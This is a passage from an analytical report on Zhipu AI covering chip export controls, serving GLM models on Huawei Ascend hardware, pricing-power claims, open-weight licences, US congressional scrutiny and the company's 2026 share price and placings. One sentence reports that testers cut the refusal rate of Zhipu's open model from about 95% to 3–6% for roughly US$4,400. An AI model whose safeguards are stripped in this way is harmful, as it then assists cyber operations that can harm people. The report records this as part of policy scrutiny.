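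Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it had all the core technology it needed (Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). Zhipu may have had the knowledge it needed to build models, but it still depends on other companies for chips.

The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole since 2022. If it relaxed those rules, Zhipu would still need its own licence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Zhipu would probably benefit only indirectly, for example by renting the chips from a Chinese company that could buy them.

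Renting can also give Chinese companies access to chips outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 essay, notes that remote access to advanced American chips has no customer caps. Cloud providers don't publish how much computing their Chinese customers use. Zhipu rents most of its computing but has not disclosed how much, if any, comes from such providers.

Zhipu reported that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026, and attributed much of the surge to OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents carry out tasks. Zhipu's "Claw Plan", launched in March, gained 400,000 subscribers in 20 days. The company was already rationing its Coding Plan and needed chips it could obtain quickly, and domestic ones didn't require an American licence.

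### Working with less memory

Zhipu says memory is the main technical constraint on domestic chips. Memory capacity determines how much data a chip can hold, and bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read it. Both matter most when users send very long inputs.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, handling many tokens at once, which keeps the chips' calculating units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the earlier text.

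At one byte per parameter, GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters take up 40 gigabytes. A group of chips that can read 4,000 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most 100 tokens a second for a single user if it produced one token per pass, however fast it could calculate. Serving several users together lets them share parameter reads, but each additional user's cache takes up more memory.

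#### Lower-precision numbers

Zhipu saves memory capacity and bandwidth by storing parameters as less precise numbers. On Ascend chips, it stores the experts, which hold most of GLM-5's parameters, as 4-bit numbers and most other parts of the model as 8-bit numbers. A 4-bit number takes up half the space of an 8-bit number but can have only 16 values instead of 256.

The total and active parameter counts imply that about 727 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters belong to the experts it chooses between. Storing each of those in half a byte shrinks the model from about 744 gigabytes to about 380. It then fits on a single Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server with more room for users' caches.

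Rounding can make a model less accurate, especially when a few values are much larger than the rest. If most numbers in a group lie between −1 and 1 but one is 50, a scale wide enough for the 50 leaves very few steps for the others. Zhipu uses a method called QuaRot to reduce the effect of such outliers. It also trained GLM-5 with 4-bit numbers during an early stage of post-training to adapt it to the rounding.

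Zhipu reports no significant loss of accuracy, but its account of the Ascend work gives no test scores for the compressed model.

#### Fused kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a chip. If each operation has its own kernel, the chip may write a result to memory and then read it back for the next operation. A fused kernel combines several operations and avoids some of these reads and writes.

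Zhipu wrote three kernels, or low-level chip programs, to run GLM-5 on Ascend. The first scores earlier tokens for sparse attention and selects the highest-scoring ones in a single operation. The second fetches the selected tokens from the cache while it calculates attention. The third merges 13 small preparatory steps and divides the work between two kinds of processing unit on the chip.

Every type of chip needs its own version of this work, so supporting seven makers is expensive. Zhipu's engineers used GLM-5.3 to help write and tune kernels for GLM-5.3-Flash, and the company says this halved development time. People who spoke to Chang (2026) for *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* said Zhipu has also bought XCore Sigma, which makes software for running models on chips from different vendors.

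#### Extra computation for less data movement

Bandwidth is scarcer than computing power on these chips, so extra computation can be worthwhile if it reduces the amount of data they read. GLM-5 does this with multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. In Zhipu's tests, the average accepted length was 2.76 tokens. Wrong guesses waste computation, but the chips read the parameters fewer times per token generated. The saving is smaller than 2.76-fold because the chips may have to read the parameters of different experts for different guesses.

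Zhipu also spreads the experts across more chips, so that each chip stores fewer of them and has more room for caches. The chips then have to send each other more data, so Zhipu built its own high-bandwidth network to connect them.

#### Separating reading from writing

Zhipu runs GLM-5.3-Flash on separate groups of machines for processing prompts, generating answers, and handling images and other non-text input. If the same machines processed prompts and generated answers, a long new prompt could delay answers already in progress.

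The company can then size each group of machines to match demand. For example, if programmers send huge files but ask for short answers, it can add machines for reading without adding any for writing. But the cache has to travel across the network between the two stages.

Zhipu also used these methods on a model that is easier to serve than its full-size ones. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active, both less than half of GLM-5's figures. Some of its layers also use a more efficient form of attention. Serving it entirely from domestic chips therefore doesn't show that Zhipu can do the same for its full-size models at a reasonable cost.

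### How strong is the performance evidence?

Zhipu made all but the last of the performance claims in this table.

| Date (2026) | Claim | Who measured it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | One Ascend server performs like a foreign "dual-GPU" cluster | Zhipu | The foreign chip and the speeds |
| March | GLM's efficiency on domestic chips is comparable to that on leading foreign chips | Zhipu | The chips, the workload and any figures |
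| August | The service is three times as fast as the first version on the same hardware | Zhipu | The starting speed |
| August | Cost-performance in coding is comparable to that of mainstream imported chips | Zhipu | The chips and their prices |
| December | DeepSeek's model writes 138 tokens a second on Ascend chips | DeepSeek | The cost of running the chips |

The February comparison is hard to interpret. Two of Nvidia's H100 chips have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, far too little even for the compressed GLM-5. Zhipu may have meant two servers, each with several chips. If it meant two chips, it was comparing them with a server that contains several Ascend chips, which shows little about how one chip compares with another.

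The March claim is the broadest and has the least support. In August Zhipu more cautiously compared cost-performance in coding instead of efficiency in general, and used "mainstream imported" chips as the standard instead of top ones. A slower chip can match a faster one on cost-performance if it is cheap enough. The August claim is therefore easier to believe, but it doesn't show that domestic chips are as fast.

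The threefold speed-up shows how much Zhipu's software improved. Early software for unfamiliar hardware often runs slowly, so a large gain over the first attempt doesn't show how close the result is to the performance of Nvidia's chips.

The evidence that the service handled heavy traffic is better than the evidence that it ran on domestic chips. In its anonymous test, GLM-5.3-Flash processed about 120 million tokens a second and topped the usage ranking on OpenRouter, one of the two platforms involved. But the platforms' users couldn't see which chips produced the answers. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Zhipu named no chip maker, published no throughput or power figures, and had no independent confirmation. He assumes the chips are Huawei's because no other Chinese maker seems able to supply so many.

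#### DeepSeek's figures for Ascend

DeepSeek has published much more detail about its use of Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek put revenue at RMB118 per chip per hour at off-peak prices (Ye, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026).

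The short wait depends heavily on caching. According to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), 97.2% of the input tokens were already in the system's cache, so it had to process only about 2,800 new tokens for a typical request. This much reuse is normal for coding agents, which repeatedly send the same files, but a user with a new 98,000-token document would wait longer.

DeepSeek left parts of its system out of the release, including the shared cache and the software that coordinates reading and writing, so outsiders can't easily reproduce the whole service. But they can inspect the core code and test it on Ascend chips. This makes Zhipu's claim to serve a large model economically on domestic chips more believable, although it isn't a test of Zhipu's own cluster.

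DeepSeek's revenue figure also suggests that Zhipu's chips may not be very busy. Zhipu says it has more than 100,000 domestic chips, and its August sales rate was about RMB900 million a month. Even if those chips had produced all of its sales, each would have earned about RMB12 an hour, a tenth of DeepSeek's figure. The chips themselves are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some of Zhipu's may have come into use late in the month, stood idle at night or handled free traffic, while DeepSeek's figure may be for busy machines.

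### The size of the clusters

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines a comparable site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates from the number of cooling units visible in satellite images that four buildings could supply computers with 286 megawatts. It then uses estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

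They concluded that three of the buildings were running about 113,000 Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000.

If Zhipu's 100,000 chips were also 910Cs, they would be equivalent to about 76,000 H100s. The cluster would be almost as powerful as one of China's largest AI data centres, and its chip count would be equal to about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. It would have only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

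#### The one-gigawatt report

Chang reported in July that Zhipu had completed a one-gigawatt data centre that used only Chinese chips and would train and run GLM models. Chang cited unnamed people, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The report is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If Horinger's four buildings have similar power capacities, its chips use about two kilowatts each. At that rate, a full one-gigawatt centre would hold about 500,000 chips, more than half of all the 910Cs sold by March. Zhipu's 100,000 would need only about 200 megawatts. Cottier and Bye also searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

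Even at an assumed price of RMB50,000 per chip, 500,000 chips would cost RMB25 billion, more than six times the cash shown in Zhipu's accounts at the end of June. The company could not have paid for a full centre of that size from its own funds before the July share sale.

A partner may own the site and rent it to Zhipu, which would fit how the company buys most of its computing. One gigawatt may also be the planned capacity, with chips installed in only part of the site so far. Either explanation is more plausible than Zhipu having built a full one-gigawatt centre for itself.

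### Do the controls still limit Zhipu?

The evidence that Zhipu has worked around the export controls is strongest for inference. Within about 19 months of being added to the Entity List, it was serving a popular model entirely on domestic chips. By September, managers no longer saw computing supply as a major short-term constraint. DeepSeek's results suggest that Zhipu is not a special case.

Zhipu can also reach customers without supplying the chips itself. According to Yicai Global, Chinese and foreign cloud companies have agreed to run its models on their computers for a share of the revenue. The foreign partners may well use Nvidia chips. These agreements let Zhipu serve more customers without making it more reliant on domestic chips.

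Export controls may still limit the company because domestic chips are in short supply. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Zhipu has to compete for those chips with much larger companies. Its managers declared the shortage over only after raising billions of dollars, so the effect of the controls may now be higher computing costs.

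Estimates of the supply gap vary, but all are large. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic and calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

Memory is an important reason for the gap. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Zhipu's software can use the memory on each chip better, but it can't increase the number of chips Huawei can finish.

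#### Training is a harder test

Training needs more memory than inference because the chips must hold both the parameters and the information needed to adjust them. A fault in one chip during training can interrupt thousands of others, whereas during inference the company can send requests to another copy of the model.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, DeepSeek had similar trouble earlier, when using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model.

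Training on domestic chips may still be possible at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan did it, Zhipu could probably do the same with enough chips and time, but it has not made a comparable claim.

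Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference (running finished models) to domestic chips could free more advanced ones for developing new models. If Zhipu served customers on domestic chips, it could have more time for training on any foreign chips it can use.

Zhipu could also divide reinforcement learning between the two kinds of chip, with domestic chips generating attempts and the others updating the model, since its system already uses separate processors for these tasks. But both sets of processors need to calculate in almost exactly the same way. When GLM-5's selection of earlier tokens differed slightly between them, training became unstable, so Zhipu switched to a slower method that always gives the same result. Using chips from two makers would make such differences harder to avoid.

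## The argument that better models earn pricing power

Pricing power is a seller's ability to raise prices without losing its customers to rivals. In its March 2026 filing, Knowledge Atlas Technology claimed that the GLM models had earned it this power, and summed up its strategy in a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hoped-for system that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The "upper bound of intelligence" is roughly the hardest work a model can do. The company wrote that whoever controls this upper bound "holds the pricing power", citing the 83% rise in its API prices.

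### What the formula can mean

Neither factor has an agreed unit. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* says the upper bound determines how much value a user gets from each token. If so, the formula multiplies value per token by the number of tokens, which gives total value by definition. The formula would be just as true of a bad model, so it can't show that the strategy works.

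Using a benchmark score as the first factor makes the formula testable, but multiplying by a score makes little sense because scores have no natural zero. A model that scores 60 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 30. The formula's prediction is also too high. Zhipu's flagship scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of 2025 and 60 in August 2026, while token use grew more than 40-fold. The formula would therefore predict at least a 57-fold rise in value, but August's cloud sales, as implied by ARR, were only about 33 times the monthly average for the second half of 2025.

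Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work, because a model that reasons at length uses more of them for the same job. Zhipu reported in August that its models now need fewer tokens per task, which is good for customers but reduces the formula's second factor.

The formula also leaves out competitors. The value of a job to the customer limits what a supplier can charge, but the price of the next-best model usually matters more. Better models will raise Zhipu's profits only if customers pay more for capability, GLM stays among the best models, token use keeps growing, and free model weights don't make prices collapse.

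### Do customers pay more for a better model?

Zhipu expects better models to earn more because they can take on different kinds of work. In August it described a series of stages that starts with chat and moves through coding and agents to Co-work. The highest stage is a model that pursues long-term goals unsupervised. Each stage has a threshold; Co-work, for example, makes commercial sense only if experts are willing to check the model's output instead of redoing it.

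Suppose a job costs RMB1,000 when a person does it, and a model can attempt it for RMB20 in tokens. Checking the model's result takes RMB200 worth of a person's time, and if the model has failed, the person redoes the job for the full RMB1,000. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, the average cost is RMB620. At 80% it is RMB420. The better model saves the buyer RMB200 per job, ten times the price of the tokens, so its supplier could charge far more for them. But if a second supplier offers the same reliability for RMB20, the first has little room to raise its price.

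Zhipu raised prices during a shortage of computing power, so the increases may reflect that shortage rather than the quality of its models. In the March filing, the company described "computing power panic" among customers but concluded that high-level intelligence was scarce.

Zhipu's best reply is that Coding Plan sales rose sharply in August, even though it had raised prices again when rationing ended. But launch discounts, a new model and months of unmet demand all contributed to the increase.

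Price differences between developers are further evidence. GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a key benchmark at about a fifth of the running cost, according to the Miami Herald. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, put the Coding Plan at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium subscriptions. Customers may be willing to pay a lot for a small gain in capability, or for trust and support that benchmarks don't measure. Either way, Zhipu was raising prices that were far below Anthropic's, which is much easier than charging as much as the market leader.

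Zhipu's figures suggest that customers have received much of the benefit of its improvements. Between GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.3, its models' score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 32 to 60, while the cost per task stayed at about US$0.20. Zhipu says even the much cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2. If newer models finish a job with fewer tokens, Zhipu can raise the price per token without the customer paying more for the job.

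A better test would be whether prices hold when computing power is plentiful. Zhipu's figure for the rise in its average price dates from 31 August, about two weeks before managers said that a lack of computing power no longer held back short-term growth.

### Can Zhipu stay near the front?

In the interim announcement, Zhipu compared 27 flagship models that five developers had released since September 2025, or about one every two weeks. At that pace, a lead may not last long. Zhipu argued that improving quickly and cheaply matters more than topping a ranking at one moment. This is a sensible way to run a laboratory but a weaker basis for pricing power, because a customer who can choose among several good models has no reason to pay extra for one.

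Zhipu's rivals also have plenty of money. In October, DeepSeek was raising at least US$12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). That is more than the roughly US$9 billion Zhipu arranged between July and September. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). Alibaba has also begun publishing its biggest Qwen models.

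Zhipu has kept up so far. A month of extra post-training turned GLM-5.2 into the much stronger GLM-5.3, and people familiar with Zhipu's finances told 36Kr that it had become China's largest model developer by ARR, KrASIA reports. But Zhipu may not repeat this success, especially since rivals can use the same training methods.

Zhipu may have a better chance of standing out in a narrower field such as cybersecurity. In September, NIST, the US standards agency, identified Zhipu's newest open model as the most capable open model yet for cyber operations, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Cybersecurity is also the main use in Zhipu's Co-work orders, Yicai Global reported. Zhipu says it prices Co-work by completed task, so these orders could show what customers will pay for a result. But Zhipu ranked GLM behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting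 software flaws.

### Token use and switching

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because they usually reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its history. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 60,000 at the last, for a total of 930,000. Suppliers often charge much less for text they have recently processed, so revenue rises more slowly than the token count.

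The agent program OpenClaw made this kind of use more widely known in early 2026, and Zhipu tailored its GLM-5-Turbo model to the program. From the start of the year to the end of August, daily active paying users grew about sevenfold and token use grew more than 40-fold, so use per paying user rose nearly sixfold if free traffic was a small part of the total. The platform passed 10 million developers in November, according to Yicai's *智谱跌超3%* (2026).

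The growth is therefore well supported, but keeping it is harder because a customer that uses a model through an API can often switch by changing a few settings and testing the results. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

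Zhipu has benefited from this freedom. Within a week of its release, Ox-Alpha, the anonymous version of GLM-5.3-Flash, was the most-used model on both platforms that offered it. The platforms' total traffic rose by more than 20%, so some of the use was new. But Ox-Alpha was free, as Brand and Lambert (2026) point out in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. The test showed how fast developers will try a good free model, but not how many will stay when they have to pay or when another company offers the next one.

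Other customers have switched to Zhipu's competitors. Lindy, an American maker of AI assistants, moved from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters moved document review from Claude to its own model, which is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhipu could lose work to cheaper models just as American developers have.

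Zhipu is responding by selling more than model access. Its coding tool, ZCode, manages a project's files, calls other software and checks the results. ZCode and Co-work should both make it harder for customers to leave. But if DoorDash's estimate is typical, even a deeply embedded model protects its supplier for months rather than years.

### Charging for a model that anyone can download

Open weights threaten Zhipu's prices more directly, because customers can keep using GLM while buying access from someone else. A hosting company can download the model, run it on its own machines and sell access without having paid to train it.

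Zhipu spent about RMB75 on direct costs for every RMB100 of cloud sales in the first half of 2026. If the licence allowed it, a host with the same direct costs could charge about 25% less and break even. At that price, Zhipu would have nothing left for research, which cost more than twice its cloud revenue in those six months.

#### What the licences allow

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and earlier models in the series under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the software. It wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Brand and Lambert found that Chinese developers with leading models were generally becoming more restrictive.

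| Model | Licence | Main condition for a company selling access |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu's own | Pass Zhipu's security review if group revenue exceeds US$10 billion in any 12 months |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sign a commercial agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Sign an agreement above a revenue threshold |

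The GLM-5.3 threshold counts revenue from all sources for a company and its affiliates, so it applies to the biggest cloud providers and exempts most specialist hosts, which can still sell access without asking Zhipu. The clause requires a review, not a payment, but Zhipu sets the scope of the review, so a large provider has to negotiate with it. Brand and Lambert also note that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which makes it hard for some companies to tell whether the rule applies to them.

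The new licence protects only part of Zhipu's range. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, confirms that GLM-5.3-Flash has an unmodified MIT licence, so any host can sell the model Zhipu designed for heavy, price-sensitive use. A company that dislikes the GLM-5.3 terms can also keep using GLM-5.2.

#### From free hosting to shared revenue

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was selling access to GLM-5 through its Bedrock service by 18 March (AWS, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Zhipu wrote in its filing that month that it was still "exploring" revenue sharing with foreign computing platforms, so it probably earned nothing from Bedrock sales at first. In July, Goldman Sachs suggested that Chinese developers might start charging cloud platforms for "paid weights" (Dina, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*, 2026). Dina noted that the developers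 earned almost nothing when others hosted their models.

That changed on 6 October, when AWS added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock and agreed to pay Zhipu a usage-based share of revenue, according to National Business Daily's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Zhipu has similar agreements with other foreign cloud companies and with Alibaba Cloud. Huawei Cloud already offers the model and has agreed in principle to share revenue (TMTPost's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*).

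The AWS deal is some of the best evidence for Zhipu's argument. Amazon is well above the US$10 billion threshold, so the new licence probably gave Zhipu more bargaining power. But AWS could have kept offering GLM-5.2 without an agreement. It accepted one for GLM-5.3, which suggests that the improvement was worth paying for.

The companies have not disclosed Zhipu's share, so the amount could be large or trivial. Suppose foreign customers paid Zhipu RMB100 million for GLM and paid other hosts RMB900 million, roughly the split in traffic after GLM-5.2 came out. A 10% share of the hosts' sales would bring Zhipu another RMB90 million with almost no computing cost. But the deals could also draw away customers who would otherwise have paid Zhipu directly.

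Neither AWS's March announcement nor the October reports give Bedrock's prices for GLM, so they don't show whether AWS charges less than Zhipu. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of how open weights affect the price.

Zhipu also has a reason to accept some lost sales. According to Lawfare, its product director, Zixuan Li, said in late 2025 that the company needed to be open for people to use its models. In August, Zhipu added that wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks. That benefit is smaller when customers run GLM themselves, since a downloaded model doesn't automatically send data back to Zhipu.

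### Demand and resistance abroad

American interest in Chinese open models is strong. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an inquiry into why American companies use these models. The inquiry began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen concluded that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

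Their examples involve heavy use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs versions of Qwen that handle about 80,000 customer-service interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a Moonshot model. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least US$5,000 each in computing and serving costs. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the previous year.

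Bot Mutiny's most important finding for Zhipu's argument, though, is that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer. Widespread use had produced no revenue for the companies that trained the models. Moreover, Airbnb's and Cursor's products use models from Alibaba and Moonshot, so they show demand for Chinese open models in general more than for GLM.

#### Washington

The chairmen want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend an American open-model programme and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. Separately, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

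Zhipu is more exposed than most of its rivals because it is on the Entity List and its models are good at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. According to the committee's report, testers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated US$4,400. Zhipu has denied military ties (The Wire China, 2025). Foreign governments therefore have a reason to keep GLM out because of the skill that sells best in Co-work.

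Hosting by an American company answers the objection about data security. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that data security depends on who owns and operates the server, Semafor reports. A customer who uses GLM on Bedrock doesn't have to send data to Zhipu. But American hosting wouldn't exempt GLM from the proposed federal ban, which would apply to models according to where their developers are based, and it doesn't settle concerns about what the model itself might do.

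The Entity List doesn't cover what American companies buy from Zhipu, so it doesn't by itself prevent a revenue-sharing deal, though new sanctions might. The United States was also drafting plans in August to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). That could affect sales well beyond America.

#### Beijing

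Chinese policy is uncertain too. Beijing has promoted open models, but it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thinks Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open weights. Strict limits on publishing weights would make it harder for foreign hosts to undercut Zhipu, but Zhipu would lose the free distribution that made GLM known abroad. If the limits covered access through cloud services, they could also end the revenue-sharing deals.

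### Which premises the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for growing token use. It also supports the claim that Zhipu can keep its models close to the best available, at least over the past year, though GLM has rarely had a clear lead that would let the company charge more than its rivals.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that customers will pay more for more capable models. Customers accepted higher prices during a shortage, and AWS agreed to share revenue on a better model when it could have kept an older one for free. Zhipu has not yet been tested on whether it can hold its prices when customers can easily find computing power elsewhere.

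Zhipu has begun to show that it can earn money from models it gives away, but the amounts are still unknown. The evidence suggests that customer loyalty is weak, since most API users can leave quickly and many have switched before. If Zhipu's sales keep rising, growth in use is a better-supported explanation than pricing power.

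## Market value and the money raised since

Zhipu's market value was about HK$156 billion (US$20 billion) on 24 November 2026, when its shares closed at HK$319. The figure is the closing price multiplied by the 487.6 million shares Zhipu had at the end of that month, according to Z.AI's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), its monthly share return to the Hong Kong exchange.

Zhipu raises money only when it issues new shares or borrows. When one investor sells existing shares to another, the payment goes to the seller. Between January and September 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$75.7 billion before costs, HK$52.1 billion of it from new shares and HK$23.6 billion from bonds. Market value affects how much it can raise, because at a higher share price it needs to issue fewer shares for the same sum.

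The HK$156 billion also includes 224.5 million unlisted shares, which cannot be traded on the exchange. The other 263.1 million are H shares, the kind that mainland companies list in Hong Kong. The total is based on the assumption that an unlisted share is worth the same as an H share.

### The share price from January to December

| Date (2026) | Share price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) | Event |
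|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.20 (offer price) | 51 | Listing |
| 22 June | 2,980 (highest during the day) | 1,329 | Rally after GLM-5.2 |
| 17 July | 1,186 (during the day) | about 550 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 11 September | 793 (close) | 369 | Last close before the second placing |
| 17 September | 740 (close) | 361 | Higher ARR guidance |
| 24 November | 319 (close) | 156 | First trading day after GLM-5.4 |

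The release of GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June set off the steepest part of the rise. Zhipu's shares closed 32% higher that Monday. A week later they rose as much as 42% in one morning, taking the company's value above HK$1 trillion. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, attributed the surge to optimism about Zhipu's contest with American developers. GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena's list for building web pages, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Elon Musk estimated that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in early 2027, and Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

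Dina's *Zhipu share sale* (2026) suggests, as a second reason, that investors were betting Zhipu could fill the gap left by Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in early June and then shut down.

At the peak, Zhipu was worth more than 1,500 times its 2025 revenue. Yicai Global dates the peak to 26 June, but Feng had already reported the HK$2,980 price on the morning of 22 June. National Business Daily's *港股智谱跌超10%* (2026) reported that the shares fell to HK$2,092 on 26 June.

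The price began to drop within days. On 24 June the shares gave up most of a 16% gain after Bloomberg reported that Zhipu was considering a large share sale, and closed at HK$2,174. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that they fell 23% during the day on 17 July after Moonshot, a rival, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 came out less than five weeks after the model behind Zhipu's rally, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights within ten days.

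#### What drove the fall in September

Zhipu's shares fell 9.1% to HK$721 on 14 September, the first trading day after it announced a plan to raise US$5 billion. Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026) links the fall to that plan and notes that shares often drop when a company issues new ones.

But much of the month's decline came earlier. News of the deal came out after the market closed on 11 September, according to Now Finance's *智譜傳配股及發可換債券共籌391億*, and the shares had already lost about 10% the day before. Now Finance also reported that DeepSeek had launched a cheap model that was hurting Zhipu and other rivals. The wider market was weak too, with the Hang Seng, Hong Kong's main share index, falling on all five days that week and losing 845 points. Zhipu closed that Friday at HK$793, 11% below the five-day average of HK$891.90 given in Eastmoney's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元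 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026).

DeepSeek's model and the weak market probably started the fall, and the share sale made it worse. The shares recovered slightly to HK$740 after managers raised their ARR guidance.

#### October to December

Between 17 September and 24 November the shares lost another 57%. Some of the fall had little to do with Zhipu. On 20 November, for example, the shares fell 10% to HK$323.60 (National Business Daily, *智谱港股跌超10%*, 2026), but the games company NetEase fell almost 18% the same morning and South Korea's market was down more than 4%.

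Investors had also stopped rewarding new models. GLM-5.4 came out after trading ended on 23 November, and the next day the shares rose at first but closed 6.2% lower.

Zhipu's share price was still swinging widely in early December. On the morning of 4 December, Zhipu was up 20% and MiniMax 48%, according to National Business Daily's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). By the close, the gains had shrunk to just over 2% and 17%, according to Eastmoney's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

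### Two placings

Zhipu carried out two placings in 2026. A placing is a sale of new shares to selected investors, usually arranged within a day or two and priced below the market price. The table compares the two placings with the January listing and the September bonds.

| Month | What Zhipu sold | Price per share (HK$) | Raised before costs (HK$ billion) | Share of the enlarged company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
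| January | 43.0 million shares | 116.20 | 5.0 | 9.7% |
| July | 19.8 million shares | 1,588 | 31.4 | 4.2% |
| September | 22.0 million shares | 714 | 15.7 | 4.5% |
| September | Convertible bonds | 892.50 on conversion | 23.6 | 5.1% if all convert |

Zhipu's high share price let it raise six times as much in the July placing as it had in January, while selling fewer than half as many shares. To raise the same HK$31.4 billion at HK$319 a share, the company would have to issue about 98 million shares, or 17% of its enlarged share capital.

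The July deal was priced 13% below the previous day's close, but the shares rose as much as 9% to HK$1,989 on the morning of the announcement. Cao (2026), in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, noted that demand stayed strong even though the cornerstone investors from the January listing had just become free to sell. By 24 November, shares bought in the July deal had lost 80% of their value, and those bought in the September placing had lost 55%.

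#### How much the placings cost existing shareholders

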